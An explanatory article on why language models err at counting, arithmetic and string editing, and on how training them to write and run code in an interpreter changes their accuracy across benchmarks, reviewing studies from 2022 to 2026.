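# Language models that write and run code for exact computation: how they are trained and where they fail

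## Why would a language model run code to count, calculate or edit text?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of everything before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Many of these models can also write a short program, send it to a code interpreter, and read the result before they answer. The interpreter is separate software that runs the program and returns its printed output or an error message. Models use it for data analysis and charts, and also for simpler tasks such as counting letters or multiplying two numbers.

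Counting, calculating and editing text are forms of exact symbolic computation, in which fixed rules turn one string of symbols into another and only one output is right. For example, the letter r occurs three times in "strawberry", 48,317 × 72,094 is 3,483,365,798, and deleting every third character from "strawberry" leaves "stawery". One line of Python code can solve any of these problems. A language model that uses text reasoning, meaning that it generates words and runs no code, can get all of them wrong because of how it takes in text and how much work it can do before it has to write something down.

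### Tokens hide the letters

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols in a large body of text. As a result, common words become single tokens and rare words are split into several. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, which doesn't indicate the letters in the token, and the network uses that number to look up the list of values it computes with.

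*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of character-level tasks, gives an example in which Google's Gemma 4 31B answered that "undeclared" has eleven letters instead of ten. The model's tokenizer splits the word into "unde", "cl" and "ared", so the model receives three numbers. To count the letters correctly, it would need to have learned from other text that these numbers stand for four, two and four letters.

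Digits go through the same process. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-rithmetic* that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 48317 becomes 483 and 17. The value of a group then depends on how many digits follow it. Here 483 means 483 hundreds, but at the start of a six-digit number it would mean 483 thousands.

Models learn a good deal about spelling in training, from sources such as dictionaries, word games and typing errors. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this knowledge: information that is present with the word whatever the prompt, and a signal that appears late, in response to the question, and grows with model size. The study counts only accuracy above what simple predictors achieve from facts such as word length, since long words tend to contain more of any letter. But partial knowledge of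 spelling is a poor basis for editing strings. Deleting every third character from "strawberry" requires the position of each letter, and the result, "stawery", is a non-word whose tokens have no regular relation to those of the original.

### A fixed amount of work per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. To produce a token, the model runs its input through the same fixed number of layers once, whether the token is easy or hard to work out. The model therefore can't complete a calculation while producing a single token if the calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers can carry out.

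Multiplication is also awkward because carries move from right to left, while the model writes from left to right. A model that answers 48,317 × 72,094 directly has to get the first digits right before it has written any of the columns whose carries affect them.

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows the limit in a very small model, with six layers and about 10.6 million parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). The model learned to write out partial products when multiplying. For 983 × 43, it starts with 900 × 40, works out 9 × 4 = 36 and appends three zeros. It got the single-digit products and the zeros right, and it could add two numbers with near-perfect accuracy. But the format then required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step, and it scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication. A deeper model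 would handle longer sums, but any model with a fixed number of layers will fail on some sum that is too long for it.

A model could also avoid the calculation by storing answers. Dave, Kifer and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Symbolic Capabilities of Large Language Models*, worked out what that would cost. Counting a letter takes a very simple machine, with three internal states, a register that holds the letter and a counter. Multiplication takes a slightly bigger one. A table of stored products, on the other hand, grows explosively. There are 10^(2D) pairs of numbers with up to D digits, and each entry holds up to 4D digits (two factors and a product twice as long), at log₂10 or about 3.3 bits per digit. The table therefore needs

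4D × 10^(2D) × log₂10 bits.

Dave and colleagues use an estimate from earlier work that a language model can store two bits per parameter. At that rate, storing all products of two four-digit numbers would take more than 2 billion parameters, while the machine would need 28 parameters. For five-digit numbers, the formula gives roughly 330 billion parameters for the multiplication table alone.

Models do learn more than a table of answers, but when Dave and colleagues tested eight models, accuracy fell as the number of symbols rose, in a pattern they judged closer to stored answers than to a learned rule. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to small base models, which have had only their initial training on text. In small Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, a wrong digit in the lower columns was usually odd when the correct digit was odd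 and even when it was even. Wrong digits further left tended to be off by one, as after a missed carry. This looks like a partly learned procedure, and it produces wrong answers that a reader would have trouble spotting.

### Writing the steps out

One remedy is to let the model write out intermediate steps. The model makes a pass through its layers for each token it writes, and later passes can use what earlier ones produced, so the text serves as memory and the total computation grows with its length. For "strawberry", the model can spell the word letter by letter and keep a running count. For the product, it can write down 25 single-digit multiplications and add the results in stages. Reasoning models, also called thinking models, are trained to do this at length before they answer.

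Each step a model writes out is also a prediction, so it can be wrong. If each step has an independent probability p of error, and no error is corrected later, the probability that all n steps are right is (1 − p)^n. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of a correct answer is 95% after 50 steps and about 61% after 500. Long multiplication soon requires hundreds of steps because the number of single-digit products grows with the square of the factors' length. Multiplying two 22-digit numbers takes 484 of these products.

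Real models come fairly close to this formula in at least one case. Bie and colleagues at Google asked leading models of 2025 to add two random numbers and write only the answer, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model without a code interpreter fell well below full accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Two kinds of error accounted for 88% of the mistakes made by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those by GPT-5 and 92% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a misalignment error, the model adds as if one number had moved sideways by a few places. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that sums to 9 or fails to carry from a column that sums to 10.

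To test for independence, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 such borderline columns, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of those columns each model got right before its first carry error. The counts often closely matched the formula's prediction, most of all for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better on the last borderline column than the formula predicts.

Misaligning digits is a different kind of error, since a single shift ruins the whole sum, and it seems to be partly caused by how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which is when its tokenizer leaves no short group at the end. Giving each digit its own token would not obviously help, because models that do so misaligned digits more often overall.

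A model may do better than the formula predicts if it checks its working and catches a slip, but it may also do far worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave seven models chains of small operations in which each result feeds the next. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini solved all the chains of up to four steps and none of the longer ones, even though any answer within 0.5% counted as correct. If the error rate per step were constant, accuracy would fall gradually as the chains got longer. The sudden drop suggests that the model's method itself broke down at some length.

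### The word-counting experiments of 2024

In 2024 the strawberry question became a standing joke about language models because GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, got it wrong. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested GPT-4o and eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on similar questions. They drew 500 English words at random and asked four questions about each: how often a given letter occurs, whether the word contains a given substring, how many characters it has, and how many distinct characters.

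| Question | GPT-4o | Best open-weight model | Weakest open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of a letter | 82.4% | 60.8% (InternLM 2) | 27.2% (DeepSeek V2) |
| Substring present or not | 87.4% | 73.0% (Phi 3) | 50.3% (InternLM 2) |
| Number of characters | 92.0% | 74.6% (Llama 3) | 26.0% (Gemma 1) |
| Number of distinct characters | 89.2% | 70.2% (Phi 3) | 4.4% (Gemma 1) |

The correct answer was yes for half of the substring questions and no for the other half, so the models that scored lowest on them did no better than random guessing. Meta's Llama 3 counted letters correctly only 34.6% of the time, though it solved 78.9% of a standard set of grade-school word problems, a supposedly harder task.

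Xu and Ma then tested three popular explanations, starting with tokenization. They put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, altered the words in other ways, and forced the tokenizer to split each word into single characters. None of these changes consistently improved performance, and some made it worse. They concluded that tokenization was not the cause.

A second explanation was that models had seen too little character-level text. Xu and Ma asked models for the sentiment of film reviews and short messages spelled out character by character. Accuracy dropped only slightly, which is evidence against this explanation. A third explanation, based on a theoretical result about transformers, implies that words with many different letters should be harder. But among words of the same length, the number of distinct letters made no clear difference. Accuracy did fall once words were longer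 than ten characters.

The conclusion about tokenization goes further than the experiment supports. A model trained on subword tokens has seen few words split into single letters, so subword tokenization could still contribute to counting errors even if splitting words at test time doesn't help. The sentiment test is also weak evidence about counting, since a model can recognise a spelled-out "terrible" without counting anything.

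Later evidence again suggests that tokens cause errors. Larni and colleagues asked models for the length of English words and sorted the results by the number of tokens in each word. Without a thinking phase, accuracy was 97.7% for words of one token and 46.2% for words of six or more; with thinking, it was 100% and 75%. The drop is partly explained by length, since longer words have more tokens. Comparing the English words with random strings of the same lengths removes that problem. Tokenizers split random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for the English words, so the model gets more information about individual letters. If familiarity determined accuracy, the English words would be easier. Of 197 comparisons across models and tasks, 25 showed a significant difference, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier. Tokens are therefore a real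 cause of errors, but evidently one of several, since most comparisons showed no significant difference.

Xu and Ma also looked for remedies. Asking for step-by-step reasoning brought GPT-4o close to 100% on all four questions. Further training of Llama 3 on worked examples of letter counting raised its score on that question from 34.6% to 70.4% but lowered its score on distinct characters from 57.8% to 35.0%, so what it learned was narrow. Models specially trained in programming did no better than ordinary ones when they answered in words, but when explicitly asked for Python code, the same models wrote code that solved the tasks.

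### What the models of 2026 manage without tools

Small models still count badly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, all released in 2024, count letters with accuracy close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and that they fall back on simple answer patterns instead of counting. Newer and somewhat larger models do much better on related questions. Larni and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and several could almost always correctly tell whether a word contained a given letter. When asked for the length of a word, with four worked examples in the prompt, the Qwen3.5 models scored 69.8% at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion.

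Neither of these is quite the strawberry question, and the test did not include the strongest commercial models. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) states that robust counting "remains elusive for current models", but it relies on studies from 2024. The best models of late 2026 probably count letters in ordinary words correctly nearly every time. There is less reason to expect this for long or unusual strings.

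Language models have become much better at multiplication. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and 4% of four-digit ones, as cited by Patil and colleagues. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) is an informal test of seven multiplications of increasing length, each asked five times. In May 2025, no model solved the hardest, which multiplies two nine-digit numbers. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The site does not list the tool settings, and seven multiplications are very few, but a five-digit multiplication such as 48,317 × 72,094 now looks easy for a leading model.

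Longer numbers still cause errors. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee et al., 2026) tested seven models on squaring numbers of 4 to 40 digits, 22 on average. Without a tool, GPT-5.5 was right 81% of the time. The best of the six open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was right 11% of the time, and the others 0 or 1%. With a calculator, GPT-5.5 made no errors. The test capped each response at 512 tokens, too few to write out the hundreds of single-digit products in a 22-digit square, so a higher limit would probably have raised the unaided score. GPT-5.5 was right 99% of the time without a tool when multiplying two to seven numbers of at most four digits each.

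A larger thinking allowance uses more tokens, however, and sometimes lowers accuracy. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested Google's Gemini 3 on elementary number tasks with its thinking set to minimal and then to high. On numbers longer than the benchmark's normal range, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0%, while the average request grew from 293 tokens to 6,247. On numbers within the normal range, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%. Some of Ni's other scores look too low to reflect ability (26.4% for the minimal setting on grade-school word problems, for instance), so the exact percentages may be unreliable. But Larni and colleagues also found a case where thinking lowered accuracy. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without thinking and 88.6% with it.

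Language models, at least those of moderate size, are still worse at editing text by position than at counting or calculating. Larni and colleagues gave models documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the characters between two numbered positions. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 6.75%, and no other scored above 0.5%. Deleting every third character of a long text also requires keeping track of position, over thousands of characters. Larni and colleagues recommend using ordinary program code for such operations until models of a different design are available.

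### How the code loop works

Suppose a user asks a model with a code interpreter how many r's are in "strawberry". The exchange between the model and the interpreter then looks like this.

1. The model writes a script. It generates tokens as it always does, but these form a program, and special markers set the program apart from ordinary text.

```python
word = "strawberry"
print(word.count("r"))
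```

2. Generation pauses. The software that operates the model recognises the closing marker, stops requesting tokens and sends the script to the interpreter. One such request to an outside program is a tool call.

3. The sandbox runs the script. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment with limits on time, memory and network access, so that faulty or harmful code can do little damage. Python holds the word as a sequence of ten characters, compares each with "r" and prints 3.

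4. The output joins the context. The operating software appends the printed 3 to the text so far, which is the context the model reads for its next token. If the script had crashed, the error message would go there.

5. The model continues. It reads the 3 as it reads everything else, and writes that the word has three r's. After an error message it can write a corrected script, and the loop starts again.

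When a model alternates in this way between text and tool calls, and reads each result before going on, researchers speak of tool-integrated reasoning.

Each of the earlier obstacles now matters less. To write the script, the model has to reproduce "strawberry" but does not need to know how it is spelled. It can emit the same tokens it read, and the software converts them to characters on the way out. Depth is no longer a limit, since the interpreter can repeat an operation as often as the program demands. And the chance of a slip no longer grows with every step of the calculation, because the model writes the rule once and the machine applies it. The other two examples take one line each:

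```python
print(48317 * 72094)
print("".join(c for i, c in enumerate("strawberry", 1) if i % 3 != 0))
```

The first prints 3483365798. The second numbers the characters from 1, drops those whose number is divisible by three, and prints "stawery". The same rule would work for a string of ten thousand characters, but the model would have to copy the string into the script without error, unless it was already in a file the program could open.

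A model with a code tool still has to call the tool, supply the right data, write a program that answers the question, and pass on the result. In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better than any model without it, but it still made some mistakes, which occurred when it did not use the tool or miscopied the sum the tool returned.

### Where the method came from

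Two research groups published the basic idea in November 2022. In *Program-Aided Language Models*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues showed a model a few word problems with solutions in Python, then gave it a new problem and had an interpreter run the program it wrote. *Program of Thoughts*, by Chen and colleagues, proposed much the same method, in which the model sets up the calculation and the interpreter carries it out. Both methods needed only worked examples in the prompt and left the model itself unchanged. They usually took the program's output as the answer, without returning it to the model. Gao and colleagues also made GSM-Hard, a test set that replaces the small numbers in grade-school problems with large ones. Wu and colleagues were still using it in 2026.

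In February 2023, Schick and colleagues at Meta presented Toolformer, a language model trained to use tools. They had a model insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. The tools were simple and did not include a general code interpreter. OpenAI announced one for ChatGPT, called Code Interpreter, in March 2023 and opened it to paying subscribers in July. It gave the model a Python sandbox, accepted files from users, and let the model read each result and try again.

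Most later work trains models for this loop using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. In supervised fine-tuning, a model that has finished its initial training learns to reproduce example trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the question, the model's text and code, the outputs returned and the final answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training adjusts it to favour those that earn a higher reward, for example by reaching a correct final answer. Toolformer is an early method similar to supervised fine-tuning, but unusual in that the model wrote its own examples.

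## On which tasks does running code help, and on which does it hurt?

Running code helps most when a short, well-known procedure turns clearly defined input into the answer, as in counting or multiplying. It can lower accuracy when the difficulty lies in understanding the question, or when the model can't write a correct program. In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared text and code on SymBench, a benchmark of 37 tasks ranging from arithmetic and string editing to logic puzzles, board games and robot planning. They built it to test the CodeSteer model, a small model trained to guide a larger one in choosing between text and code. A program generates the questions, so the researchers can make a task harder, for example by using larger numbers.

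### Text against code on SymBench

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o under several conditions. In All Text, it reasoned step by step in words. In All Code, it analysed the question and then wrote a program, whose output counted as the answer. In Code Interpreter, it received only the question and chose whether to use OpenAI's tool of that name. Each task had 100 questions, and programs had 30 seconds to finish. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ten of the tasks.

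| Task | What the model has to do | All Text | All Code | Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Count a letter in a long word and list its positions | 11 | 100 | 89 |
| Number Multiply | Multiply whole numbers | 8 | 100 | 75 |
| String Insertion | Insert characters after certain patterns | 8 | 100 | 89 |
| Statistical Counting | Add up points for runs of repeated letters | 32 | 95 | 89 |
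| Standard Sudoku | Complete a sudoku grid | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GSM-Hard | Solve word problems with large numbers | 80 | 83 | 79 |
| Date Understanding | Work out a date from a few sentences | 88 | 72 | 76 |
| Blocksworld | Plan moves that stack blocks in a given order | 52 | 32 | 42 |
| BoxNet | Plan how robot arms pass boxes to their goals | 30 | 1 | 37 |
| Game 24 | Combine given numbers to make 24 | 23 | 11 | 18 |

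All Code beat All Text on 23 of the 37 tasks and lost on 14. With only 100 questions per task, many of these gaps are small enough to be chance. Counting only gaps of more than 15 points, All Code won on 13 tasks and lost on four: BoxNet, Blocksworld, Date Understanding, and a card game in which the model deduces an opponent's moves. All Code gained about 90 points or more on four tasks, while its worst loss was 29 points.

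On BoxNet, GPT-4o did worse only when it was told to write code. It scored 37% both with Code Interpreter and with the plain question and no tool, probably because it was free to plan in words in both cases. The same freedom lowered its score by 25 points on Number Multiply, where it sometimes multiplied in text and got the answer wrong.

The choice of tasks makes code look more useful than it would in a neutral sample. Chen and colleagues started from 45 tasks in two earlier collections of symbolic problems and kept 37 that were still hard for GPT-4o. Tasks that the model already handled well leave little room for code to improve on text, so dropping them widens the average gap. But the filter was loose, since one of the remaining tasks was deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and GPT-4o scored 98% on it when given only the question. The results are a poor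 guide to how often code would help with ordinary requests, though they are good evidence about which tasks suit it.

### Why some tasks suit code

The Letters task needs only a one- or two-line loop, and the question gives the loop's exact input. The same is true of inserting characters after a pattern or scoring runs of letters. Sudoku takes a longer program, but its rules never change, and models' training data contains many sudoku solvers. In all these cases, the model can easily describe the procedure but can't reliably carry it out itself.

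In Date Understanding, by contrast, interpreting the question is harder than the arithmetic, and code lowers the score by 16 points. In one question, a concert planned for 1 June 1943 was postponed by a day to today, and the model must give yesterday's date. Subtracting a day is trivial once the model has worked out that today is 2 June. If it misreads the sentence, a program will subtract a day from the wrong date. That explains why code doesn't help, but not why it hurts. It may hurt because a model that has to end with a program does less reasoning about what the sentences mean.

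Blocksworld is hard for a different reason. A program for it has to represent which block stands on which, list the legal moves, and search for a sequence that produces the required stack. Such programs exist, and Chen and colleagues count Blocksworld among the problems that code can solve completely. GPT-4o's 32% therefore measures how well it wrote these programs. On BoxLift, a related task in which robots lift boxes together, they give an example where GPT-4o's program looped forever on a question the model could partly answer in words. Code still did better on BoxLift on average, with 68% against 56% for answers in words.

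A low score for code may have little to do with the task, as Game 24 shows. A short program can try every order of the numbers with every combination of operations and brackets. But when Chen and colleagues simply asked for code, GPT-4o often wrote text-like code, which prints or checks an answer the model has already guessed. Given 3, 5, 8 and 13, it guessed (3 × 8) − (13 − 5), which is 16 rather than 24, and wrote a program that evaluated this expression. With instructions from the software framework AutoGen instead, its score rose from 11% to 88%.

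Losses caused by bad programs should shrink as models get better at programming, but even a perfect program can't correct a model's misreading of the question.

### Where text reasoning has caught up

Text reasoning has improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and the improvement was already visible in early 2025. Chen and colleagues also ran SymBench on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early reasoning models that worked only in text. They divided each score by the best that any method achieved on that task, then averaged the results across tasks. On this scale o1 scored 82.7 and R1 76.8, compared with 70.5 for GPT-4o with Code Interpreter. Both reasoning models solved every Blocksworld question. They did much worse on long, mechanical tasks, where o1, for example, scored 61% on Letters, 43% on Number Multiply and 0% on sudoku.

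By late 2026 the best models could do most elementary exercises in text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions were built from ones that at least one of five recent models had answered wrongly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Only 44 of the questions test arithmetic or following rules on symbols, so these scores don't measure exact computation specifically. But most of the remaining errors were in reading images, and extra reasoning helped far more on text and symbols. On short symbolic problems, code now helps a leading model mainly by making its answers consistent, since a correct script gives the same output on every run.

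On harder problems, code still makes a clear difference. The fairest way to measure it is to test the same model with and without a tool. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this on mathematics competitions in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, to alternate between text and Python. The resulting TRICE models could make up to 128 tool calls per question and answered each question eight times. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

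| Benchmark | TRICE-4B, text only | TRICE-4B, with code | TRICE-30B, text only | TRICE-30B, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (US school competition) | 79.2 | 96.7 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (Harvard–MIT tournament) | 71.3 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME (harder than AIME) | 58.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench (Olympiad level) | 61.0 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 (hardest Olympiad problems) | 5.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

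Code added roughly 8 to 18 points on every benchmark. Training a model to use tools can damage its reasoning in text, which would exaggerate this gain, but that doesn't seem to have happened to the larger model, TRICE-30B. Without code, it did at least as well on every benchmark as the Qwen3 model it came from. The smaller model, also without code, lost about three points on AIME and gained on the other four benchmarks.

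A better model can also provide part of this advantage without code. Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-35B scored 94.2% on AIME in text, halfway between TRICE-30B's two results. The far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 90.8% on HMMT in text, close to TRICE-30B's 92.5% with code. On BeyondAIME the gap was wider, at 76.8% against 82.5%. So if the model is large or recent enough, text reasoning nearly matches code on the easier competitions, but less so on the harder ones.

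Cheng and colleagues also found that offering a tool can hurt a model that hasn't learned to use it. When they gave the original Qwen3 30B reasoning model a Python tool on BeyondAIME, its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, although it made almost no tool calls in 400 attempts. A version of the model without long reasoning called the tool 1.38 times per attempt, and its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 39.5%. Running code can't explain the reasoning model's loss, since it ran almost none. The researchers think the change in the prompt disrupts the model's usual reasoning.

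Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish scores both with and without code, so it is harder to say how much these models gain from it. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Both models used tools, and there are no scores without tools for comparison. GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but OpenAI does not state whether it ran code. In one direct comparison for a recent leading model, the squaring test by Wu and colleagues, a calculator removed all of GPT-5.5's errors.

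### Solutions too long to write out

Some calculations are too long to write out in text, however good text reasoning becomes. Lin and Xu (2025) make this argument formally in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. Suppose a problem requires checking each of ten million numbers. A program can do this with a loop that takes a few dozen tokens, no matter how many times it runs. A model working in text has to write out every check, which would take 100 million tokens at ten tokens each. The models in Lin and Xu's experiments could write at most 16,384 tokens, enough for about 1,600 checks.

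To compare what is possible in each case, Lin and Xu group trajectories by method. Two trajectories are equivalent if they solve the same problem x with the same core algorithm, and [y] stands for the group that contains trajectory y. The cost of a trajectory is the number of tokens in the prompt, in the model's own writing, and in everything that passes to and from the tool. A method is feasible for model M within a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of producing at least one version of it that fits:

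there is a y′ in [y] with M(y′ | x) > 0 and cost(y′) ≤ B.

Their theorem states that the methods feasible in text are a strict subset of those feasible with a tool. The proof has two steps. First, a model with a tool can still use any text method by not calling the tool. Second, if the number of steps in a method grows with problem size, writing them out will exceed any fixed token budget on a large enough problem, while the program stays about the same length and still fits.

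The theorem is about methods, and a problem may have more than one. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one by one is impractical in text, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. Working in text fails only when no such shortcut exists or the model doesn't find it. "Feasible" also requires only that the model's chance of writing the right program is above zero, so the theorem doesn't show how often it will succeed. The budget counts tokens but not computing time, so a short program that searches every possible arrangement may fit the budget and still run for years.

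SymBench provides some evidence that the limit matters in practice. When Chen and colleagues made four of its tasks steadily harder, o1 and GPT-4o without code eventually failed, while methods that used code held up. Lin and Xu tested Qwen3-8B more broadly, on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They compared the original model, working in text, with a version trained by reinforcement learning to use Python, and gave each 256 attempts at every problem. The version with Python solved 15.4% of the problems that the text model never solved, and failed on 1.8% that the text model did solve.

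Both of those percentages are shares of all 512 problems, or about 79 and 9 problems. The version with Python had extra training as well as a tool, so the comparison does not isolate the tool's effect. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning in text alone did not expand the set of problems a model could solve given many attempts. If that holds here, most of the difference is due to the tool.

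Running code can help even on problems that are not mostly calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem from 1, for abstract problems that need mathematical insight, to 5, for those that a textbook algorithm solves directly. The version with Python had its largest lead at the top of the scale, but it was still ahead by about 9% after 256 attempts on problems rated 2.5 or below.

The models' solutions suggest how code helps there. In some, the model uses reasoning to reduce the problem to a smaller one that it can solve by search. In others, it experiments with code. On one problem, the model derived a candidate answer of √3 from a simple case, tested it numerically on others, and only then looked for an algebraic proof. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that TRICE-30B used code more often to explore small cases and search through possibilities than for precise arithmetic.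 But automatic grading in such tests generally checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a pattern it found by experiment but did not prove. Code may help less with abstract problems when a full proof is required.

### Inputs too long to read or retype

The token-budget argument holds only if the program can already access the data. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations, which a library function solves in one call. The call is short, but the system has a million coefficients. If they are in the prompt, the model has to read them all and copy them into its script, so the program is no longer short.

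*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that avoids this by keeping the user's input out of the model's context. The system can run on top of an existing model.

1. The operating software stores the entire input as a variable in a Python session. The session stays open, so variables survive from one script to the next.

2. The model receives only a short description of the variable: its length, its first few characters, and how to access the rest.

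3. The model writes code that searches the variable, cuts it into pieces or prints parts of it. It sees only the beginning of long printouts, so that they can't fill its context either.

4. The code can itself call a language model on any piece of the input, even thousands of times in a loop, and store the replies in new variables.

5. When the model has built its answer, it stores it in a variable named Final, and the software returns the contents to the user.

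In the example of deleting every third character from a long text, this means the model doesn't have to copy the text. The answer can also be longer than anything the model could write itself.

Step 4 lets the model combine code with the interpretation that code alone can't provide. Suppose the input is a list of thousands of questions and the user wants to know how many of them ask about a place. Counting is easy for a program, but recognising a question about a place is not. The model could write something like this, where `ask_model` sends a piece of text to a language model:

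```python
count = 0
for question in questions:
    reply = ask_model("Does this ask about a place? Reply yes or no: " + question)
    if reply == "yes":
        count += 1
print(count)
```

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-5, whose context holds 272,000 tokens, and used the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the calls inside the code. CodeQA contains questions about large collections of program files. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model must piece together an answer from a few of 1,000 documents. As in the example above, the answer in OOLONG depends on nearly every line of the input, while OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of lines. The table gives scores out of 100 and includes OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that could read the input from a file.

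| Method, all with GPT-5 | CodeQA (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole input | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no model calls inside the code | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of model calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
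| Recursive, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus only because the input did not fit into its context. OpenCode did as well as the recursive system on this benchmark and on CodeQA, so putting the input where code can search it is enough there. The recursive calls matter when the model has to interpret most of the input. Without them, the model searched for keywords in OOLONG and did worse than GPT-5 reading the whole list. OOLONG had only 50 questions and OOLONG-Pairs 20, so small differences in those columns mean little, but the gap between 4.8 and 58.0 is too large to be chance.

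With one level of calls, an average OOLONG question cost $0.43, about three times as much as having GPT-5 read the input directly. On CodeQA the recursive system was slightly cheaper, at $0.11 against $0.13. A few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the averages. The recursive system consistently beat plain GPT-5 only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens, so letting the model read a shorter document directly is usually simpler.

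Newer models are also much better at reading long inputs. The MRCR test requires a model to find and reproduce particular passages among similar ones. On inputs of about half a million to a million tokens, OpenAI lists a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 73.8% for its predecessor. This weakens the case for using code to search when the answer is in a few places, but it is less informative about tasks like OOLONG, where the model has to use almost everything it reads.

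Recursive calls can also hurt. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model that made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, scored 66.0 on CodeQA with no calls inside the code and 44.0 with three levels of them. Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of many linked steps. Compared with GPT-5.2 without code, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 93.0% on chess and from 53.6% to 86.7% on logic, but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science. When they added hints on how to split up the problems, accuracy rose to 32.0% on mathematics and 46.0% on computer science, higher than without code. GPT-5.2 could evidently solve many of the parts but was bad at dividing up these problems on its own.

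## How well do models judge when they need code?

Language models are often poor judges of when to run code. They try to solve some problems in text that they can't reliably solve that way, and they call tools for others that they would have solved without help. Which error is more common depends on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt.

### The multiplication experiment of 2024

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) provide some of the earliest evidence in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, which came a few months before CodeSteer and has the same lead author. They gave GPT-4o access to Code Interpreter and asked it to multiply numbers of increasing length, with no hint about whether to use the tool. GPT-4o was correct both on small numbers, which it multiplied in text, and on very large ones, for which it wrote code. It made errors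 on numbers in between, where it often kept working in text although the numbers were already too long for it.

Errors of this kind appear whenever a model switches to code too late. Let a be its accuracy in text at a given length, and c the probability that it uses code. If code always gives the right product, and the choice of method is otherwise random, the error rate is

(1 − c)(1 − a).

The error rate is close to zero for short numbers, where a is near 1, and for long numbers, where c is near 1. If a and c are both 50% at some length in between, the model gets a quarter of the answers wrong. To avoid that, c has to rise before a falls.

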